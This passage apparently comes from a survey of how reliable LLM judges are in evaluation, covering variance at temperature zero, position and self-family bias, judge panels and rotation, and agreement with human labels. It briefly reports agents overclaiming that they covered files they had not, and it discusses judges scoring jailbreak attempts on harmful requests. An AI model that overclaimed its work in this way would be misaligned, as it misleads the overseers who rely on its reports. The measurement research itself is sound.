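A judge's verdicts can still vary at temperature zero, although that setting should make them repeatable. When Yagubyan repeated the choices ten times at temperature zero, the mean minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which split evenly on one question. Some of the remaining variation may again come from the changing order of the answers.

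In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) kept the order fixed. Four judges, all running on Google's cloud service, compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison disagreed on two sets of general user requests.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
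| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

This measure gives larger numbers than Yagubyan's for the same judge. If a judge makes its minority choice 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time.

Here too, all the noise came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini's choice changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates could be higher, because Ayyagari did not stop the service from returning stored responses to repeated requests.

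Ayyagari didn't test what causes the changes but suggests some likely sources. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that processes many customers' requests together may change that order as its load changes. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the judge writes, which can then change the rest of its reasoning.

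Averaging removed most of this noise. Across Gemini's ten runs, no model switched between winning and losing overall against the reference, and the same models made up the top five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a noisier judge. Its top three differed in about half of all pairs of runs on Arena-Hard, though it always ranked the same model first. Ayyagari also compared judge noise with the effect of having only 500 prompts. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard would have been too close to rank with confidence, and judge noise added at most one more pair.

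*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for verdicts on single outputs. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assessed 774 runs in which the agent had not covered all the files it was supposed to. It decided eight times per run whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it or claimed to have covered everything. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Resampling the verdicts moved each headline rate by less than one percentage point.

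Setting the judge's temperature to zero can also change the judged success rate. In the earlier example, a judge wrongly passed a recipe containing spelt in three readings out of four. If the judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, it passes that recipe every time at temperature zero. It behaves like a majority vote over many readings, so its sensitivity and specificity can both differ from those at a higher temperature.

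### Judges that are consistent and biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero and collected about 541,000 judgments. They ran three kinds of test:

- The agreement test compared one choice per pair with the benchmark's label, on MT-Bench (open-ended conversations), JudgeBench (answers that are objectively right or wrong) and RewardBench (good and bad answers to general requests).
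- The consistency test repeated each comparison three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with stored responses switched off and the answers shown in both orders. It covered 17 judges.
- The bias test, on MT-Bench, measured whether judges favoured a position or longer answers.

The consistency test measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Individual runs differed from the judge's majority choice about 3% of the time on MT-Bench and 5% on JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, changing 10% and 17% of choices.

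Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges, and swapping the order of the answers changed its choice on 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Its agreement with the correct JudgeBench labels was the third lowest. Claude Opus 4.6 was less repeatable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.958, but it had almost no position bias and agreed with the JudgeBench labels most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable and had a large position bias.

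A judge that grades one answer at a time has no order to favour, but it can be just as consistently lenient or strict.

An answer's extra length had almost no effect on the judge's choice. The correlation between the two was below 0.011 for every judge, though Norman and colleagues tested only one grading prompt.

In the agreement test on MT-Bench, the judges matched human choices 79 to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, cannot fully explain it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.8. The agreement percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, and disagreements over ties probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

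### Voting and averaging in practice

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared repeated pass-or-fail verdicts from three open-weight judges with human labels. The judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. With sampling on, alpha across each judge's three runs was only 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

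| Judge | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote slightly improved all three judges. For Qwen 3, it raised Youden's J from 0.59 to 0.61. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between single runs.

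An evaluator can sometimes learn as much from one call as from many. Before a judge writes "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the judge's probability of a pass as

p(yes) = total for "yes" tokens / (total for "yes" tokens + total for "no" tokens)

Suppose the judge answers immediately and gives the spelt recipe a 0.75 probability of "yes". With repeated sampling at a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" verdicts would approach 0.75. Averaging these probabilities over generations estimates the judged success rate without noise from sampling verdicts, though the judge's bias remains.

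*TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using the average of the judge's score distribution instead of the most likely score. Two answers may both have 4 as their most likely score, but if the next most likely is 5 for one and 3 for the other, only the average shows the difference.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two approaches in 120 settings where a judge had to identify the better of two answers. The average was more accurate in 92 of them. When GPT-4o scored answers without reasoning first, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

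Almost all of that improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The better answer had the higher average score in 72% of those ties, which adds nearly four percentage points. An evaluator who needs a pass-or-fail verdict on each answer has no ties to break, so the benefit may be smaller.

Reading the judge's score probabilities works less well when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. On RewardBench, the spread of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it wrote an explanation first. The explanation largely determines the score that follows. A different explanation might have led to a different score, so the evaluator still needs several calls to measure that variation. Many providers also don't release the probabilities.

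Asking for several estimates in one response cannot replace making several calls, because the judge generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that also asking for a weight on each of five estimates increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

High confidence doesn't show that a verdict is correct either. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) describes three judges who assessed the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting, and the judges could have said so, but the panel called the claim refuted with an average confidence of 0.96.

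### Spending verdicts where they vary

A judge's verdicts vary on only some answers, so collecting the same number of verdicts for every answer wastes many calls. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, AISTATS 2026) gives an algorithm for dividing calls among answers that aims to minimise the largest error in any answer's average score.

1. Score every answer the same number of times.
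2. Calculate the variance of each answer's scores, then increase it to allow for the small sample. Without this step, an answer that happened to get identical scores would appear to have no variance and might never get another call.
3. Give the next call to the answer with the largest increased variance divided by its number of scores so far.
4. Update that answer's variance and repeat until the budget runs out.

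If the variances were known, each answer's share of the calls would be proportional to its variance. An answer whose scores have twice the standard deviation of another's would get four times as many calls.

With high probability, the algorithm's largest error after B calls is at most about √(sum of the variances / B) times a factor that grows slowly with the number of answers and calls. The proof assumes that the judge's scores are normally distributed around each answer's true quality, and therefore that the judge is unbiased.

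Saha and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 answers, using 30 stored scores per answer from each of two small judges. They report that it needs about half as many calls as an equal split. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. In the other four, the algorithm's error after 50,000 calls was 6 to 22% higher than that of an equal split after 100,000.

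Even the smaller budget is 50 calls per answer, and every answer receives 20 calls in the first stage. The formal guarantee requires about 385 calls per answer in that stage at these settings, so it does not cover the experiment. The algorithm could save money for someone who already collects dozens of scores per answer, but it would be of little use to an evaluator who can afford only three.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* drops the assumption that scores are normally distributed and allows several judges. For each answer, its ideal allocation uses only the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. This is efficient if every judge is unbiased, as the paper assumes. Without that assumption, the rule would select a cheap judge that always gives the same wrong score.

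### How many verdicts a success rate needs

These experiments give realistic values for J, the judge's inconsistency, in the earlier variance formula, G/m + J/(m × r). With two possible verdicts, the chance that two readings of the same generation disagree is 2J, so Gemini's 4.94% disagreement rate would mean a J of about 0.025. Yagubyan's judges would have a J between about 0.07 and 0.12, depending on how their minority choices are spread.

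The table gives the standard error of the estimate for an item with a judged success rate of 0.5, if judges were this noisy on pass-or-fail verdicts.

| Design | J = 0.025 | J = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 generations, 1 verdict each | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 10 generations, 5 verdicts each | 0.152 | 0.130 |
| 20 generations, 1 verdict each | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Forty extra verdicts reduce the error by only 4% with the steadier judge and by 18% with the noisier one, still less than ten new generations would. Extra verdicts are more useful for decisions about one particular generation, such as whether to investigate a transcript flagged as harmful.

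Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs when validating a judge, Ayyagari at least five and Yagubyan at least ten. An evaluator who only wants to know how noisy the judge is needs just two verdicts on each of many generations. If 5% of 200 such pairs disagree, the standard error of the disagreement rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Judging eight generations 50 times each would also take 400 verdicts but would be much less informative. If the judge's verdicts vary on one generation in eight, as Gemini's did on Arena-Hard, a random set of eight would include none of those generations about a third of the time.

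## Experiments that change the judge

Having a judge score the same outputs repeatedly shows how consistent it is, but a consistent judge can still be too lenient or too strict. Experimenters can learn more by having several judges score the same outputs. If the success rates differ, the difference comes from the judges, and at least one of the rates must be wrong.

### Strictness and disagreement

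In a *crossed design*, every judge scores every generation, so no judge can seem more lenient than another just because it scored better answers. The table shows made-up verdicts by three judges on six gluten-free recipes, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Recipe | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
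| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pass rate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Judge Z is stricter than judge X. It passes two of the four recipes that X passes and none that X fails. Judges X and Y each pass four of the six recipes but disagree on four of them, so an evaluator who saw only the pass rates would wrongly think that X and Y were interchangeable.

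An analysis of variance separates strictness from disagreement about particular recipes. If judges differed only in strictness, each verdict should be close to the recipe's mean plus the judge's pass rate minus the overall mean. For recipe 3 and judge X, that is 0.33 + 0.67 − 0.56 = 0.44. The actual verdict is 1, which leaves 0.56 unexplained. Measured by sums of squared deviations, differences between recipes account for 40% of the variation in the table, strictness for 10%, and the unexplained remainders for 50%. Statisticians call this last part the *interaction* between judge and answer.

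With one verdict per cell, the interaction also includes judge noise. Repeating each verdict separates the two.

A judge's strictness shifts the success rate by the same amount no matter how many recipes the judge scores. Disagreement about particular recipes tends to average out, as it does for judges X and Y, but not when a model repeats the same disputed choice. For example, if X accepts ordinary oats as gluten-free, Y does not, and the model uses oats in nearly every answer to this item, the two judges will give it very different success rates.

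### Three judges on 141 safety answers

Solomon Messing used a crossed design in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Four models answered 36 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 request-answer pairs. Each pair, which the paper calls an item, is a generation in the terms used here.

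Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five grading-prompt wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

Disagreement between judges about particular answers was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. The table gives the shares from Messing's main analysis, a linear model, and from a logistic model used as a check.

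| Source of variance | Linear model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 44% | 87% |
| Repeats of the same call | 28% | 2% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 18% | 7% |
| Wording of the grading prompt, varying by answer | 4% | 3% |
| Differences between hazard categories | 4% | 0% |
| Everything else | 1% | 1% |

The judges largely agreed that about 94% of the answers were safe overall. They disagreed on a few borderline answers, such as refusals that might not have been adequate. The share due to disagreement stayed between 33% and 45% when any one judge was left out, so no single unusual judge was responsible.

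Prompt wording had little effect, but the test compared only paraphrases of one instruction, written by a language model. Messing treats the result as a lower bound. A prompt that changed the definition of "safe" could have a much larger effect.

The figure jumps from 44% to 87% because the logistic model uses log-odds instead of the linear model's probabilities. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99.8% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%, so small differences between judges become large when nearly all answers are safe. The logistic model also fixes the size of the repeat noise, so the other sources of variation look very large by comparison when a judge's repeated verdicts almost always agree.

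Messing writes that the sources rank in the same order in both models, but only the largest source is the same. Repeat noise is second in the linear model and fourth in the logistic one. The finding that judge disagreement is the largest source is therefore more reliable than any estimate of its share, and neither 44% nor 87% should be assumed to apply to another benchmark.

Messing also tested whether the disagreement came from mixing strong and weak judges, by having nine judges in three groups score 24 of the answers. Disagreement about particular answers made up 24% of the variance for the original three judges, 28% for three open-weight judges, and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in ability therefore can't be the whole explanation. The 61% share doesn't necessarily mean that stronger judges disagree more, because a share can also rise when other sources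 of variance shrink. The original judges' share was 44% in the main test but 24% in this smaller one, which used fewer answers, prompt wordings and repeats.

### What ordinary confidence intervals miss

An evaluator normally uses one judge, one prompt and one temperature, and calculates a confidence interval from the variation between answers. Messing did this for each of the 45 possible combinations and counted how often the 95% interval contained the average over all 45 combinations.

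| Task | Ordinary interval | Interval that allows for judge and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 80% | 93% |
| Political ideology, rated 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

The ordinary intervals were also about 40% too narrow on both tasks, because they leave out differences between judges and between prompts. As with judge bias, collecting more answers lowers their coverage. In a simulation by Messing where the judge, wording and temperature had effects of similar size, coverage fell from 45% with 20 answers to 5% with 2,000.

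Judges sometimes disagree too much for a wider interval to help. Messing also had the judges choose the more conservative of two answers. Depending on the settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer 5 to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22 to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55 to 71%. Messing left this task out of the coverage test because an average of three incompatible results is not a meaningful target.

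These tests treat the average over judges and settings as the correct value, so even an interval with perfect coverage of that average could miss the true success rate.

### What more judges cost and gain

Messing used the safety results to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. The full design took 120 times as many calls and cut the standard error by only another 3%. At the prices Messing paid, the design with three judges and three wordings costs about 30 cents. A judge that has to open files and run code would cost far more, so this comparison applies mainly to short answers.

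With the number of calls fixed, using fewer answers and more judges reduced the standard error by 9%. Among single changes to the full design, doubling the number of answers helped most, cutting the variance by 38.7%. Using only one judge raised the variance by 106%.

In a separate test, Messing compared the judges with nine human raters who had decided which country each of 50 answers about state institutions favoured. A single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the majority of the raters 76.3% of the time on average, with a range of 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2%, or about two more answers out of 50. The averaged result beat 73% of the single combinations, and an evaluator without human labels could not have identified the ones that did better.

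Disagreement between verdicts was a good predictor of the judge's errors. The verdicts always matched the human majority in the third of answers where they varied least across combinations, but only 54.6% of the time in the third where they varied most. An evaluator who can pay for only a few human labels could check the disputed answers first to find errors, but those labels would not give a fair estimate of the judge's overall error rate.

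### Five judges that also take the test

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu et al.) tested five models and also used them as the judges. On MT-Bench, each model answered each of 80 questions ten times, and every judge scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows average scores when each model answers each question once.

| Evaluated model | Qwen judges | Llama judges | GPT judges | Gemini judges | Claude judges |
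|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Qwen's answers scored 5.99 with one judge and 8.39 with another. On MT-Bench, a judge's average score typically differed from the average of all five judges by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the evaluated model. For an evaluator who picks one judge at random and samples one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score.

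The second benchmark, MindEval, scores simulated ten-turn therapy sessions from 1 to 5. Typical offsets were 0.4 to 0.7 points, but four of the five judges ranked the models identically. Offsets that are similar for every model shift the scores without changing the ranking.

A judge's offset varies with the benchmark and the model being scored, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored Qwen about 1.0 point below the five-judge average and Claude 0.7 below it, but scored its own answers almost exactly at the average.

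### Rotating the judges

Rotation gives each judge an equal share of the generations:

1. Shuffle the questions, so that no judge gets all the questions on one subject.
2. Send the first generation to the first judge, the second to the second judge, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last.
3. Continue the cycle from one question to the next instead of restarting it.

Rotating judges across generations requires no more verdicts than using a single judge, because each generation still gets only one. The judges' average offsets sum to zero by definition, so they cancel when each judge scores an equal share of the generations.

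Let G be the variance between a model's generations on the same question, O the variance of the judges' offsets, and R the remaining variance, which includes judge noise and disagreement about particular answers. Zhu and colleagues compare the following designs, each with V verdicts in total on a fixed set of questions. The last two columns show how often the top-ranked model on MT-Bench differed from the one ranked first using the full data.

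| Who scores | Variance of the score | Different winner, 5 verdicts per question | Different winner, 50 verdicts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | O + (G + R) / V | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each generation | (G + O + R) / V | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each generation | (5G + R) / V | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | (G + R) / V | 20% | 0.2% |

When one judge scored everything, ten times as many verdicts made no difference, because O is not divided by V. On MindEval, the winner differed about 20% of the time with a single judge and never with the other designs.

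For the same number of verdicts, how much rotation reduces variance compared with the full panel depends on G. For Llama on MT-Bench, G was 0.24 and R was 1.13, so rotation had 41% less variance. For Gemini and Claude, the estimate of G was zero and rotation did not reduce the variance.

The comparison counts only verdicts, and rotation needs five times as many generations as the full panel to produce the same number of verdicts. If the number of generations is fixed, the full panel is more precise. Its variance per Llama generation would be 0.24 + 1.13/5 = 0.46, a third of the 1.37 from rotation. Rotation therefore suits short, cheap answers, and the full panel suits long agent runs that cost much more than a verdict.

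The same reasoning applies to the success rate of a single item. Suppose five judges would pass 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a model's recipes, so the panel average is 70%. The table shows how far the estimate typically is from that average.

| Recipes | One judge, drawn at random | Random judge for each recipe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.0145 | 0.0138 |

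Most of the gain comes from using several judges instead of one. Rotating them is only slightly better than drawing a judge at random for each recipe.

### Replacing one judge with another

Evaluators often have to change judges because providers withdraw old models and release new ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two series of judges on fixed answers: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

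In three of the four datasets, the judges had to choose the better of two answers. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges on these datasets, only two showed a significant difference in accuracy after correction for multiple tests, and both were between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy was 46% with the 1.7B model and 62% with the 4B model. Accuracy did not differ significantly between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

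A bigger judge was not better on every dataset. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 judge, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but hardly changed on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons (78% to 77%). On the fourth dataset, where judges graded single answers on three levels, exact agreement with the labels fell from 60% to 53%, but with only 200 answers, this drop could be due to chance.

Two judges with equal accuracy can give different success rates, so an evaluator who changes judges should have the new judge rescore outputs that the old one scored. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether a change in the success rate came from the evaluated model or from the judge.

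The difference between two judges can depend on the evaluated model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used safety judges, the HarmBench classifier, which is based on Llama 2 13B, and the smaller StrongREJECT judge, with a threshold of 0.5 on its score. They used 5,269,564 generations from 25 models under ten kinds of attack that try to make a model answer harmful requests.

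StrongREJECT consistently gave lower attack success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the two judges varied by up to 24% between models and 25% between attacks, so a comparison of models can depend on which judge is used. The gap differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so additional training can be enough to change how a judge treats a model's answers.

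Some of the variation may arise because Beyer and colleagues scored every attempt in an attack, which lets wrongful passes accumulate. They had no human labels for these outputs, so they can't tell which judge was more accurate for each model.

### Preference for a judge's own family

Judges may favour answers from their own model family (models from the same developer and series). Bias of this kind is hard to measure because the family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a crossed design. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers.

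Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing how much support different judges gave to the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. A simpler test, which compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers, counts quality as bias. Qwen's answers were the best in the panel and Yi's were the worst, so this test overstated the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points and found none in the Yi judge.

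The preference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 over the four families. Controlling for answer length, estimated quality and human preferences did not reduce it. The models are from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies greatly overstated judges' preference for their own answers. When a judge answers a question wrongly, it usually finds the question hard, so it will probably also find the answers hard to grade and may choose its own wrong answer almost at random. As a control, the researchers replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only how much more the judge favors its own answer than the replacement.

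They applied this control to four earlier studies and found that poor grading on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. With the control, about half of the results were no longer significant. Some judges still showed a clear bias. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose comparable answers from other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 39.1%, which was 6.8 points higher than for comparable answers from other models.

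The direction of the bias also varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured the other model's, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. So an evaluator can't assume that a judge from the same family will inflate a success rate.

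Most of these studies used pairs of answers. *CAREBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring a success rate, because its judges marked single answers about child safety as acceptable or unacceptable. With controls for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges appear to respond to something in the text itself.

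### Length and familiar style

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of length by adding the same harmless padding to answers in LLMBar and leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. Their measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. In their 21-judge study, Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between extra length and a judge's choice, but they relied on natural differences in length between answers. Such differences show how much length matters in ordinary use, although answers that differ in length may also differ in quality.

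Familiar style may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A judge can measure how predictable a text is to it by calculating the probability that it would have written the text itself. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, that they gave to tokens from other families. An advantage of one standard deviation in predictability raised the odds that a judge would support an answer by about 15%, and controlling for predictability reduced the family preference by 61%.

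This is only a correlation, and predictable answers might share some other feature that makes judges choose them. A broader measure, the similarity in meaning and style between texts, did not predict the judges' choices. If predictability itself affects those choices, training a model on text from the judge or a related model could raise the trained model's success rate without improving its answers.

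### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. The full panel and rotation both recovered the five-judge ranking far more reliably than a single judge, and averaging the judges' verdicts in Messing's study brought them closer to those of human raters. Panels also make scores harder to game. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tested ten versions of a model and reported only the best score gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale through luck. Using three judges instead of one cut that gain by 30%.

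A panel does not need every available judge. The variance formula in *CyclicJudge* implies that the average score of three judges drawn from a pool of five typically differs from the average of all five by 41% as much as a single judge's score does.

The main objection is that judges often make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues had one judge vote several times on each LLMBar pair and measured the correlation between its errors. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. For Qwen3 1.7B, going from one vote to five increased accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

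Majority voting helps little when votes are strongly correlated. In their model, if a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 78% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.7 between votes it is right only 70.4% of the time. Juries of different models also did worse than independent votes would have, so using different model families does not guarantee independent errors.

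Awuni and colleagues also found that changing the mix of model families on the judge panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. If most of the judges came from one family, the panel's average would reflect that family's preference.

The evaluator must also decide how to combine the verdicts. In the invented table, averaging all 18 verdicts gives a success rate of 0.56. If a recipe instead needs a majority of passing verdicts to succeed, only the first two do, and the rate falls to 0.33. As with repeated verdicts from one judge, averaging preserves the mean success rate, while voting can change it. Under rotation, each generation gets a single verdict, so the evaluator can only average.

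Disagreement between judges puts a lower bound on their largest error. If their estimates of the success rate for the same generations range from 0.50 to 0.90, at least one estimate is off by 0.20 or more, whatever the true rate is. Agreement doesn't show that the error is small, because a whole panel can agree on verdicts that people reject. Measuring how far a panel's average is from the true success rate requires trusted labels.

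## Comparisons of judges with human labels

When two judges give different success rates for the same generations, human labels can show which rate is closer to the truth and whether each is too high or too low. The reliability of this comparison is limited by how well people agree on what counts as success.

### Judges err in both directions

In a safety test, the judge looks for harm, so a wrongful pass means it flagged a harmless answer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared several safety judges with labels on which two people agreed. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, matched the labels on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were wrongful passes. ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google, made the opposite error, missing 10 answers that people thought complied with a harmful request.

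A judge can find nearly every answer that people label a success and still overestimate the success rate. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-5.2 found 94% of the answers that people had labelled as full compliance, but only 58% of its compliance verdicts matched the human labels. It therefore counted 0.94/0.58, or about 1.6 times, as many compliant answers as people did. Judges can also be too harsh. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges were stricter than experts about whether research plans met a rubric.

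A judge that ranks models correctly can still give wrong success rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But on a five-point scale, it scored other models' answers an average of 0.48 points lower than people did, and its own answers 0.70 points lower. If a pass required a score of 4, most of the models would get lower pass rates from the judge than from people.

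### Judges that pass nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied a task on which most outputs are good. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that the student hadn't written.

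Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because 92.5% of the feedback was valid. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would classify 91% of the feedback correctly, while one that passed everything would classify 92.5% correctly.

The judged-rate equation shows how such a judge affects success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also in the table, caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but passed the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

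| True success rate | Judged rate, agreeable judge | Judged rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 0.925 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

With the agreeable judge, a model with a true success rate of 0.20 appears to succeed four times in five, and about three-quarters of its recorded successes are false. This bias is larger than the sampling error even with a single generation. A true difference of 0.60 between two models' success rates shrinks to 0.13.

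The last row is close to the real data, and there the agreeable judge looks better than Gemini. An evaluator who picked the judge with the overall rate closest to the human rate would pick the agreeable judge, then get badly inflated rates for weaker models. The judges' largest single error was an underestimate, although Jain and colleagues describe them as consistently too generous. People found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' figures ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

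Voting helped only a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. No voting rule could have caught about a quarter of the invalid feedback, because none of the 14 judges objected to it. The study covers one task and models released up to 2025, so newer judges may be better at detecting invalid feedback.

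### Near-chance accuracy on harmful outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for judges of harmful outputs. The researchers used five attacks to try to make four open-weight models comply with 100 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. One attack relied on repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured whether the model was trying to comply, so an output could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

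1,437 outputs (22%) were labeled harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls from rating 1 to rating 5.

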